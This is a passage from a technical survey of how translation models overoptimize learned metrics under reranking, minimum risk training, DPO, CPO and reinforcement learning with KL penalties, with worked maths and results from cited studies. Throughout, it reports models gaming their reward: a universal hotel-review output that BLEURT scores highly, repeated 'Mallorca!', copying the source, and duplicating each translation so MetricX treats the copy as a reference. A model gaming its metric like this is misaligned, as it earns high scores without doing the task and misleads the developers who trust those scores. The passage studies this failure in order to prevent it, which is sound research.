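(A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative. BERTScore matches words by their representations in a pretrained language model.)

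After training on BLEURT, the model translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same German text, a slightly garbled hotel review praising the location and the staff. It translated another 386 with a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT gave this review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well for any source.

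The translation model could easily produce a hotel review because the English–German training data contain many of them. BLEURT's developers built part of its training data from translation corpora, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this is why BLEURT tolerates such sentences.

BARTScore failed differently. For German–English, the most common outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. BARTScore scores a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it, and isn't trained on human ratings. A likelihood used as the target is therefore as open to exploitation as a learned metric, and repetition is an easy way to raise it.

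With BLEURT as the target, the other metrics stayed steady in all three directions into English but dropped significantly in the directions out of English. All of Shu and colleagues' directions were into English, which may be why they saw no universal translations. BLEURT kept rising for 5,750 steps in the English–German run, compared with 100 for German–English, so a developer who watched only BLEURT would have seen no reason to stop.

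### What the likelihood loss changed

Yan and colleagues then repeated the English–German BLEURT run with an ordinary likelihood loss on the human translations mixed in:

loss = λ · risk + (1 − λ) · likelihood loss

As the share of the likelihood loss grew, the other metrics fell less, and then stopped falling. The best results came at λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.4, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady instead of falling by 100% or more as they had before, and COMET rose instead of falling by 435%.

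These weights look much larger than Google's 0.017, but the difference may come from the units. Training software often averages the likelihood loss over tokens. If it did so here, λ = 0.6 gives a weight of 0.4 / (0.6 × 30) = 0.022 BLEURT points per nat for a 30-token sentence, and λ = 0.4 gives 0.05.

Two alternatives to the likelihood loss also worked well. Minimum risk training without the likelihood loss, stopped before it collapsed, improved BLEURT and COMET more than the mixture did, but with somewhat lower BLEU and BERTScore. The mixture has the advantage that nobody has to choose when to stop. The second alternative, training on BLEURT and COMET together, raised COMET by about 14.5%, maintained BLEU and BERTScore, and eliminated the repeated outputs. All of these comparisons rely on automatic metrics.

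### Direct preference optimization

Preference training uses the metric only to sort translations into pairs. For each source sentence, the developer collects several translations, scores them, and stores a preferred one, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. The model learns from these pairs without generating new translations during training.

The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed for human preferences between language model responses. They rearrange the formula for p\* to get the reward, which is β log(p\*/p₀) plus a term that cancels in any comparison of two outputs. The loss is

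−log σ(β · [log(p(y_w)/p₀(y_w)) − log(p(y_l)/p₀(y_l))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference in reward into the probability that a rater prefers y_w.

The better and the poor translation from the four-output example form a preference pair, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.199 under the starting model. At the start of training p equals p₀, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.05, the log ratios become 0.41 and −1.38, a difference of 1.79 nats. The loss is then 0.608 at β = 0.1, where σ(0.179) = 0.545, and 0.252 at β = 0.7, where σ(1.25) = 0.778.

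A larger β therefore makes the loss small with less change to the model. To reach σ = 0.9, the difference between the log ratios has to be 22 nats at β = 0.1 but only 3.1 nats at β = 0.7. Beyond that point, the loss does little to separate the two outputs further.

β has a looser meaning here than in reranking or reinforcement learning. The size of the gap in metric score has dropped out of the loss, so a pair that differs by 0.001 points counts as much as one that differs by 0.5, and β is no longer a price in metric points. It also sets no firm limit on the divergence. The derivation assumes raters who sometimes disagree, whereas a metric labels the same pair the same way every time. The loss then keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the two outputs move apart, and reaches its minimum at no finite distance for any β. In practice the length of the run and the size of the updates decide where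 the model ends up, along with β.

### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss contains only the difference between the two log ratios, so the preferred output can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other outputs | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.199 | 0.501 | 0.693 |
| Intended change | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.608 |
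| Both fall | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.555 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the model now produces an output outside the pair 97% of the time. That output could be the adequate translation or the wrong-language one, and the loss would be the same.

The preferred output starts at a probability of 0.3 and cannot exceed 1, so it can contribute at most 1.2 nats to the difference in log probability. The rejected output's log probability can fall without limit. If the loss requires a difference of 22 nats, nearly all of it has to come from making the rejected output less likely. Two translations of one sentence usually share most of their words, so an update that makes the rejected one much less likely can easily lower the preferred one's probability too.

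DPO compares p with p₀ only on the stored pairs. If the missing probability goes to an output outside those pairs, no term in the loss measures it. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning would capture this shift, because it is computed on outputs the model has just generated.

### DPO at different values of β

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the aim was to get the benefit of MBR decoding without its cost. The researchers sampled translations from BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual language model with 7.1 billion parameters, ranked them by their average similarity to one another according to BLEURT, and trained the model on pairs from the ranking. The starting model was BLOOMZ-mt itself. For Chinese–English, with eight samples per sentence, they varied β:

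| β | BLEURT | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 77.0 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 73.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 77.9 | 17.6 |

At β = 0.1, the default from the original DPO work, BLEURT was 4.2 points above the untrained model while COMET was 5.7 points below it. Yang and colleagues noticed repetitive outputs at small values of β. Only β = 0.7 and β = 0.9 improved both BLEURT and COMET without lowering BLEU.

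They used β = 0.7 for their main results. With ordinary beam search, the trained BLOOMZ-mt scored 65.1 on BLEURT and 77.9 on COMET for the WMT 2022 Chinese–English test set. MBR with 32 samples from the untrained model scored 64.8 and 77.2. The method did less well where MBR itself improved results little. For French–English, with a version of the model already fine-tuned on human translations, COMET fell from 86.6 to 83.4. No people rated these outputs.

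### CPO puts a likelihood loss in place of the starting model

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, removed the starting model from DPO and added a likelihood loss. Their method, CPO, minimizes

−log σ(β · [log p(y_w) − log p(y_l)]) − log p(y_w)

The left-hand term is DPO's loss with a uniform distribution in place of p₀, so the p₀ terms cancel. The right-hand term is the ordinary training loss, applied to the preferred translation.

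The added term rules out the failure in the table above. At β = 0.1, the CPO loss is 1.88 for the starting model, 1.39 after the intended change and 4.04 when both probabilities fall. It is also a large term. Taking the formula as written, the preference part can never pull on either log-probability with a weight above β, or 0.1, while the likelihood part pulls with a weight of 1. (Software that averages the likelihood loss over a 30-token sentence would reduce that to 0.033, and the preference part could then dominate.)

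The likelihood loss in CPO depends on the metric, unlike the one in Google's system and in Yan and colleagues' experiment, because it trains the model toward whichever translation the metric preferred. The training loop of He and colleagues used only this kind of likelihood loss, and it collapsed. Such a loss keeps a model near good translations only if the preferred outputs are good translations.

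Xu and colleagues made sure of that through their data. Each source sentence had three candidates: a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter translation model they were training. They used two large QE metrics, XCOMET and a version of CometKiwi, to choose the best and worst of the three. The human translation was the preferred output in only 17 to 27% of cases, depending on the language. The researchers take this as evidence that human translations are often worse than machine ones, and show an example where the human translator left out information. The metrics may also be biased toward machine output, which would give the same percentages.

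All the training runs below started from ALMA and used the same pairs. The scores are averages for translation from English into five languages:

| Training | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.87 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| Likelihood loss on the preferred output | 30.90 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 30.87 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
| CPO | 27.03 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

The likelihood loss alone brought no improvement here, although it raised XCOMET from 86.74 to 88.40 for translation into English. The preference term alone did worse than the two combined. Adding the likelihood loss to DPO also brought a significant improvement. So the two terms work better together than separately, at least on the metrics used to choose the preference pairs.

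DPO at β = 0.1 barely changed ALMA but severely degraded BLOOMZ-mt. The ALMA run lasted only about 170 updates and trained only 12 million added parameters, which probably kept the model close to its starting point regardless of the loss function.

The evidence that CPO improves translation is stronger for Chinese–English than for translation out of English. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese–English sentences from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 after CPO. BLEU fell by 2.2 points for this pair, but the human ratings deserve more trust. The fall of 4.8 BLEU points was in translation out of English, which the human evaluation did not cover. Scores on BLEURT, which is not part of the COMET family, also improved, but nobody has shown that BLEURT is reliable for translation out of English, where Yan and colleagues found its universal translations.

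### When metrics disagree after CPO

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, looked for the source of this disagreement. They trained ALMA in the same way, chose the pairs with xCOMET-QE and varied where the candidates came from. For translation out of English:

| Training | Source of the candidates | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
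|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Likelihood loss only | ALMA, GPT-4, human | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | ALMA, GPT-4, human | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO | ALMA, GPT-4 | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO | 50 samples from ALMA | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| Likelihood loss only | Human translation always preferred | 92.35 | 81.94 | 50.12 |
| CPO | Human translation always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |

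With all three sources, the likelihood loss raised every metric a little, while CPO raised the learned metrics more and lowered chrF. Taking the human translations out of the pool turned CPO's drop in chrF into a gain, but cut its improvement on CometKiwi by two thirds. Because there was no human evaluation, it is unclear whether that lost improvement was real quality in freer wording or overoptimization.

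The last two rows are the most informative about the likelihood term. In both, the term always applies to a human translation that xCOMET-QE scored above at least one alternative. The likelihood loss alone was harmless. Adding the preference term lowered every metric below the untrained model's score, including the metric used to choose the pairs, even though the likelihood term was still in the loss.

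A plausible explanation is that the rejected output in these pairs is always machine-written, often by ALMA itself. The model can then lower the loss by moving away from its usual way of translating, including its good features. DPO would penalize some of that movement through p₀, but CPO has no p₀ term.

Sampling all the candidates from ALMA limits the problem because both outputs in a pair are then reasonably likely under the starting model. The data therefore provide some of the restraint missing from the loss, as drawing candidates from p₀ does in best-of-N selection. This way, CPO kept most of its gain on the learned metrics and lost only half a chrF point.

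Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used the samples to control how far apart the two outputs were in quality. Training suffered when the gap was very wide, or when the rejected output was extremely bad or nearly as good as ALMA's usual translation. The best pairs had a preferred output about 5% above that translation on xCOMET-QE and a rejected one about 10% below it. With these pairs, xCOMET-QE reached 92.87, higher than when the pool included GPT-4 and human translations, and chrF was 49.11.

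## How score and quality change with the weight

Lowering β lets a system move further toward translations that the metric scores highly. The metric score should then keep rising, while the real quality of the translations rises at first and may later fall.

The four-output example has this shape. Suppose the true quality is 0.80 for the adequate translation, 0.90 for the better one, 0.60 for the poor one and 0.30 for the wrong-language one. The metric is then close to the truth except for the wrong-language output, which it scores at 0.95. A model that reaches the optimum p\* at each weight has these averages:

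| β | KL from p₀ (nats) | Metric score | True quality | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.4% |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.846 | 0.860 | 2.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.854 | 0.851 | 5.2% |
| 0.02 | 1.68 | 0.876 | 0.764 | 21.7% |
| 0.01 | 6.5 | 0.947 | 0.321 | 96.4% |

Differentiating the formula for p\* shows why the two columns part. As 1/β grows, average quality changes at this rate:

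d(average quality) / d(1/β) = covariance of quality and metric score, over outputs from p\*

The average metric score cannot fall as β falls, because the covariance of the score with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Average quality rises only while higher-scoring outputs also tend to be better, among the outputs the model currently produces. At β = 0.2, the model mostly varies between the poor, adequate and better translations, which the metric ranks correctly. At β = 0.02, it mostly varies between the better translation and the wrong-language output, and the metric scores the wrong-language output higher.

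The turning point therefore depends on the metric's errors. If the metric gave the wrong-language output 0.85, still far too high but below the better translation's score, quality would keep rising to 0.90. The turning point also depends on the starting model. If p₀ gave the wrong-language output a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the peak would move from a β of about 0.04 to about 0.018, and quality at the peak would rise from 0.86 to 0.89.

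The table also assumes that optimization runs to completion. A short training run may end long before reaching the optimum for its β, and reranking can only choose among the candidates in its pool. An experiment with little optimization may therefore show quality rising at every β it covers.

### Human preferences between summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured such a curve with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their models wrote summaries of Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model was trained to predict the log-odds that people would prefer one summary to another. They then used PPO to maximize this reward minus β log(p/p₀), where p₀ was a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

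Because the reward is in log-odds, the penalty can be converted into a human preference rate. The main runs used β = 0.05, so a summary that was 10 nats more likely under the trained model than under p₀ lost 0.5 points. To offset this penalty, people would have to prefer it about 62% of the time over a summary whose probability had not changed. At this weight, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

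To plot the curve, the researchers trained a series of models at different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model. People then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, people's preferences fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward was negatively correlated with their preferences.

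Samples from a model at a KL divergence of 250 nats are strange, but they still convey the rough gist of the posts, unlike the hotel reviews that Yan and colleagues got from training on BLEURT. Nearly all the samples follow one template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something, with consequences "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with a misspelled plea for help. If the summaries were 48 tokens long, the divergence averages 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token is about 180 times as likely under the trained model as under p₀.

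In a separate experiment, the researchers used different metrics to select the best of up to 2,048 samples. Quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE (which counts word overlap with a reference summary) than with the learned reward models. ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

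The starting model's log-probability likewise stopped being useful for ranking summaries. On summaries from the trained model, it agreed with people 50% of the time or less, while the reward model agreed with them 62% of the time. Degenerate outputs were presumably rare in those comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about how well log-probability guards against them.

The trained models wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of the larger model's advantage over supervised training. Part of a rise in human preference can therefore come from added length, which a length penalty would undo.

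### Fitted curves with a synthetic judge

Human judgements are too expensive to map many such curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

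Gold scores followed two simple formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain over the starting model's gold score was

- best-of-N selection: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting each curve, and b is unrelated to the weight β. The term with a describes the initial gain, and the term with b describes how overoptimization reduces that gain.

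For small changes to the model, the gain in metric score grows with the square root of the KL divergence, because the gain is proportional to the size of the change and the divergence is proportional to its square. For a model at the optimum p\*, the gain is at first about σ · √(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the score under p₀. In the four-output example at β = 0.2, this formula gives an estimated gain of 0.035, and the actual gain is 0.032.

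The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach. At 25 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and falls more slowly afterwards.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data for up to 1,000 candidates (about 6 nats). It still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the starting model, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

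Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so a larger starting model isn't necessarily harder to overoptimize.

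Random error in a metric would not by itself make quality fall. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among outputs with a given proxy score, the expected gold score then rises with slope

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the relation between proxy and gold no longer holds. A likelihood term should help most in this situation.

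KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement or the same amount of overoptimization, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. The methods' curves were much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that, at equal average reward, people judged summaries from best-of-N and PPO to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved further from p₀. A safe divergence for training therefore can't be inferred from one that is safe for reranking.

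### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of those reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues tried several penalty weights, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At higher weights, the KL divergence levelled off instead of growing throughout training. But runs with the same divergence had about the same gold score, whatever their penalty, so training without a penalty and stopping at that divergence would have done about as well.

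The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. The theory predicts this, because p\* has the highest average metric score of any model at its distance from p₀. The theory doesn't guarantee better quality, and in this experiment the higher proxy score brought no measurable improvement in gold score. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the divergence, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though the researchers could not explain why.

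A penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful, because with a suitable β a run can settle near the peak. Without a penalty, the run passes the peak unless the developer stops it in time. In both cases the developer needs some way to find the peak, which a later section covers.

It is unclear how far the result generalizes. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They measured it with one kind of task, one algorithm and a gold judge built like the proxies. Metrics and human readers may differ in ways that two similar reward models do not. An average gold score can also hide differences in rare failures between two models with the same divergence.

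Later work gives more support to the shape of the curve than to the finding about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to preference training methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

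*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests that the form of the penalty can matter. In five environments, with each penalty at its best weight, the χ² divergence often led to a higher true reward than the KL divergence. The χ² divergence averages p/p₀ instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1. If training raises an output's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, that output adds 3.1 nats to the KL divergence but 250 to the χ² divergence. The comparison does not show whether either penalty works better than stopping training at the right time.

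The closest evidence from translation is Yan and colleagues' experiment with BLEURT, where stopping training before the collapse did about as well on automatic metrics as mixing in a likelihood loss on human translations. Early stopping therefore looks like a serious alternative, although this comparison used a likelihood loss rather than a KL penalty.

Divergence can also harm performance on other tasks, which a curve for a single task does not show. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the forward KL divergence measured on a new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. If the same holds for multilingual translation models, a developer who trains on a few language pairs has a reason to limit divergence even when the metric is reliable for those pairs.

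### Regularized best-of-N selection

The most direct tests of r + β log p₀ as a selection rule come from dialogue and instruction following. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per instruction from Mistral 7B. They used one of three proxy reward models to select a response and a stronger reward model, Eurus, to judge it. The proxies' rankings agreed only loosely with Eurus's, with average rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.40.

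Adding the likelihood term improved little on selecting by the proxy alone. Besides double counting, part of the reason may be that log-probability varies widely between long responses. For one question about Broadway actors, −log p₀ ranged from 627 to 5,870 nats over 128 samples, with a standard deviation of 1,039. At β = 0.05, one standard deviation would change the combined score by 52 points. Much of that variation probably reflects length. Single-sentence translations are far shorter, so the problem should be milder there, especially with length normalization.

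Log-probability also treats "I will" and "I'll" as different outputs, despite their similar meaning. Jinnai and colleagues therefore replaced the likelihood term with the average similarity between a response and the other samples, as in MBR decoding. This average was strongly related to a response's closeness to the centre of the samples, while log-probability was almost unrelated to that closeness.

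Weights from 0.000001 to 20 were tried for the similarity term, and the best was chosen for each proxy on 1,000 development examples, with Eurus as the judge. The chosen weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. For the OASST proxy, the chosen weight was 20 on all three datasets. Since 20 was the largest weight tried, the best weight may have been higher.

With the chosen weights, the combined rule scored lower than plain best-of-N on the proxy but higher on Eurus in most settings, and a wide range of weights gave an improvement. In another test with a different gold model, the similarity term helped most when the pool was large and the proxy agreed poorly with the gold model. The term made no difference with a proxy trained on 4,000 noise-free examples. All of these judgements came from models, not people.

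Ichihara and colleagues compared several such rules on the same datasets and found that a simple one based on response length matched or outperformed the earlier methods. This suggests that in dialogue, some of the benefit of regularization may come from correcting the reward models' preferences about length. A translation's length depends mostly on its source, so the same correction might help less in translation, or might reward omissions.

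Two other recent papers study how to keep larger pools from reducing quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the true reward of best-of-N rises and then falls as N grows to 80. Sampling the output with probabilities that favour high scores reduces the fall if the developer sets the strength of that preference well. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a regularized rule and proves that its performance does not get worse as N grows. Neither paper establishes a useful β for translation metrics.

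### Sweeps in translation

Comparable experiments in translation appear scarce. The reinforcement learning systems trained on COMET, xCOMET or MetricX either keep β fixed or do not mention it in their main text. Ramos and colleagues, working on token-level rewards, varied the points for minor, major and critical errors rather than β. They found that gradual steps between the error levels gave better translations, while abrupt ones could destabilize training. *PEGRL* (2026), which trains a translation model with rewards from post-editing, assigns a reward of −1 to outputs with excessive repetition or no proper end. This penalty targets those failures directly but does not show how they would vary with β.

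Yang and colleagues' DPO experiment, described in the previous section, comes closest to showing this curve for translation. As β fell from 0.9 to 0.3, BLEURT, the metric used to build the training pairs, rose while COMET and BLEU fell, which matches the expected curve. These β values do not transfer to reranking or reinforcement learning, because β works differently in DPO.

Pool size provides indirect evidence about reranking. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Hy-MT2, scoring all 512 candidates clearly improved only the metric used for selection. This result is also consistent with overoptimization, though no people rated the outputs. The best-of-N bound limits the divergence for that pool to 5.2 nats.

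A translation sweep would need to report more than average scores at each β. In the four-output example, average quality is slightly higher at β = 0.03 than at β = 0.1, but the wrong-language output is over 12 times as common. It becomes more common at every step down the table, well before average quality starts to fall. Length relative to the source, the share of outputs in the wrong language and the rate of repetition are all easy to measure and could reveal this kind of change while the averages still look good. Human ratings at a few values of β would show whether a drop in a metric such as chrF reflects worse translations or only different wording.

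Until such experiments exist, the summarization and dialogue results are evidence that quality can start to fall while the score keeps rising, but they don't establish where this happens for translation. Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05 applies to a reward in log-odds, and Gao and colleagues' curves describe responses to open-ended instructions, so neither gives developers a number to use with COMET or MetricX.

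## Bad outputs that the penalty does not stop

One translation model collapsed into writing the wrong language even though its training included a KL penalty. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on source text alone to improve translation for low-resource languages, which have few human translations. Their main starting model was the multilingual LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca. The reward was the reference-free version of MetricX-24, on a scale from −25 to 0. They trained with GRPO on 254,000 sentences in 1,016 language directions, using eight samples per source sentence and a KL weight of β = 0.01.

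Their method, WALAR, adds a language check and a word-alignment score to the reward. To see what each part contributes, the researchers also trained with MetricX alone and with MetricX plus the language check. They state that all the runs used the same settings, so the run with MetricX alone also had the KL penalty.

| Model | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
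| Starting model | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62.0 | | |

(spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a single multilingual tokenizer, so it works for every language. The xCOMET scores use a reference, and wrong-language outputs get the lowest possible score. Both columns cover translation out of the main test languages.)

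In the opposite directions, training on MetricX alone cut spBLEU from 18.81 to 3.27. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way can end up repeating the source sentence, which gets a perfect score on the metric. Such copying would be consistent with the drop to 40 tokens, because tokenizers usually split low-resource languages into more pieces than the source languages.

MetricX had other flaws besides rewarding copying. For one English–Chinese sentence, it gave −0.66 (higher is better) to an English paraphrase of the source, −3.59 to a Japanese translation and −3.70 to a Chinese translation with invented content. In preliminary runs, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

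The language check identifies each output's language and gives any output in the wrong language a score of −25. This fixed the collapse, but spBLEU stayed below the starting model's even though xCOMET rose. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to added content. The starting model's outputs were already a third longer than the references, and training with the language check barely shortened them.

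The word-alignment score addresses missing and added content. It matches words in the source to words in the translation by comparing their representations in a multilingual embedding model. Precision is the share of translated words that have a match, so it falls when the model adds content. Recall is the share of source words that have a match, so it falls when the model omits something. The reward adds α times the F1 score, which combines the two and runs from 0 to 1. The researchers tried six values of α on a validation set, with the language check on throughout:

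| α | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

They chose α = 20 by spBLEU because training toward a neural metric can inflate scores on neural metrics in general, and because a rule-based metric is more dependable for low-resource languages. Raising α from 0 to 5 improved both spBLEU and xCOMET, which is strong evidence for using some word alignment. The evidence for 20 over 5 is weaker, because the higher value gains 1.4 points of spBLEU but loses 1.5 of xCOMET, and spBLEU may favour the literal wording that word alignment rewards.

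Native speakers compared translations from the finished WALAR model and the starting model in two directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred WALAR in 42% of cases and the starting model in 24%, with 34% ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred WALAR in 51% and the starting model in 10%, with 39% ties. Average scores from a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100 across more than 1,400 translation directions. So the repaired reward produced better translations, but the human evaluation did not compare different values of α.

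### Faults that the starting model already has

The starting model wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time, and a KL penalty only weakly discourages a fault this common. Suppose a set of outputs has total probability q under p₀. A model that produces only those outputs, in their original proportions, makes each of them 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from p₀ is −ln q.

Suppose the reference model writes in the wrong language with probability q = 0.0767 for every sentence. A trained model that always writes in the wrong language then has a KL divergence of −ln 0.0767, or about 2.6 nats, so the penalty at β = 0.01 is 0.026. If it does so 92.43% of the time, the KL is 2.1 nats and the penalty is 0.021. The forward KL, whose gradient GRPO's loss can follow, is also 2.1 nats in the 92.43% case.

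GRPO standardizes the rewards, so the penalty of 0.026 is in standard deviations, not MetricX points. If one of eight samples copies the source and scores higher than seven translations with identical scores, its advantage is √7, or 2.65, however small the difference in score. This is about a hundred times the penalty. When seven of the eight are copies, each still has an advantage of 0.38.

The actual KL divergence differed between languages. The starting model's outputs were in the wrong language about 0.3% of the time for translation into English and 17% for translation into Swahili, which would imply divergences of 5.8 and 1.8 nats. Those rates come from the model's most likely outputs rather than from samples, and the trained model probably also changed which wrong-language outputs it produced, which would increase the divergence. The penalty is still small at β = 0.01. Even a fault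 with a probability of one in a million would incur a penalty of only 0.14 standard deviations.

Part of the problem was therefore a low β, and Liu and colleagues did not test a higher one. But the β needed to contain a fault depends heavily on how common the fault is. Suppose that the faulty outputs all score 1 point more than the rest. At the optimum p\*, they make up more than half of the outputs whenever β is below 1 / ln((1 − q)/q):

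| Probability of the fault under p₀ | KL cost of always committing it (nats) | The fault dominates when β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.18 |
| 7.67% | 2.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 0.07 |

A β high enough to prevent the common faults also holds back real improvements, because the penalty is larger for a good translation that p₀ rarely produces than for a mistake it often makes. This is usually the case for low-resource languages, where developers have the most to gain from training.

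Common faults also appear more often in training samples, so training can reinforce them from the first batch. If 7.67% of outputs are in the wrong language, a group of eight samples contains at least one of them 47% of the time. For a fault that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the figure is 0.8%.

Removing a common fault also takes little KL divergence. Never writing in the wrong language takes −ln 0.9233, or 0.08 nats. Because the KL penalty is so small in either direction, the direction the model moves depends on the reward, which would explain why the language check worked so well at the same β.

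### Metric errors with heavy tails

A very rare fault can also escape the penalty if the metric overrates it by enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for scores with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) as t grows. The argument constructs a model that exploits the tail:

1. Choose a very high score t. Under p₀, outputs that score above t have a tiny probability, F(t).
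2. Build a model that produces those outputs with probability c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise behaves like p₀.
3. These outputs score at least t, so they raise the average score by about c/t × t = c or more.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)).
5. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t. Raising t therefore drives the divergence toward zero while the gain in score remains.

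The constant c can be as large as the developer likes, so a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence from p₀. If true quality has a light tail, such a model can't be much better than p₀, however high its score.

For a numerical example, set c = 1 and compare a tail of F(t) = 1/t³, which is heavy, with F(t) = e^(−t), which is not:

| t | Share of outputs above t in the new model | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
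|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 nats | 1.00 nats |

The gain in average score stays at about 1.5 points with the heavy tail and 1 point with the exponential one, but the KL penalty is close to zero only with the heavy tail.

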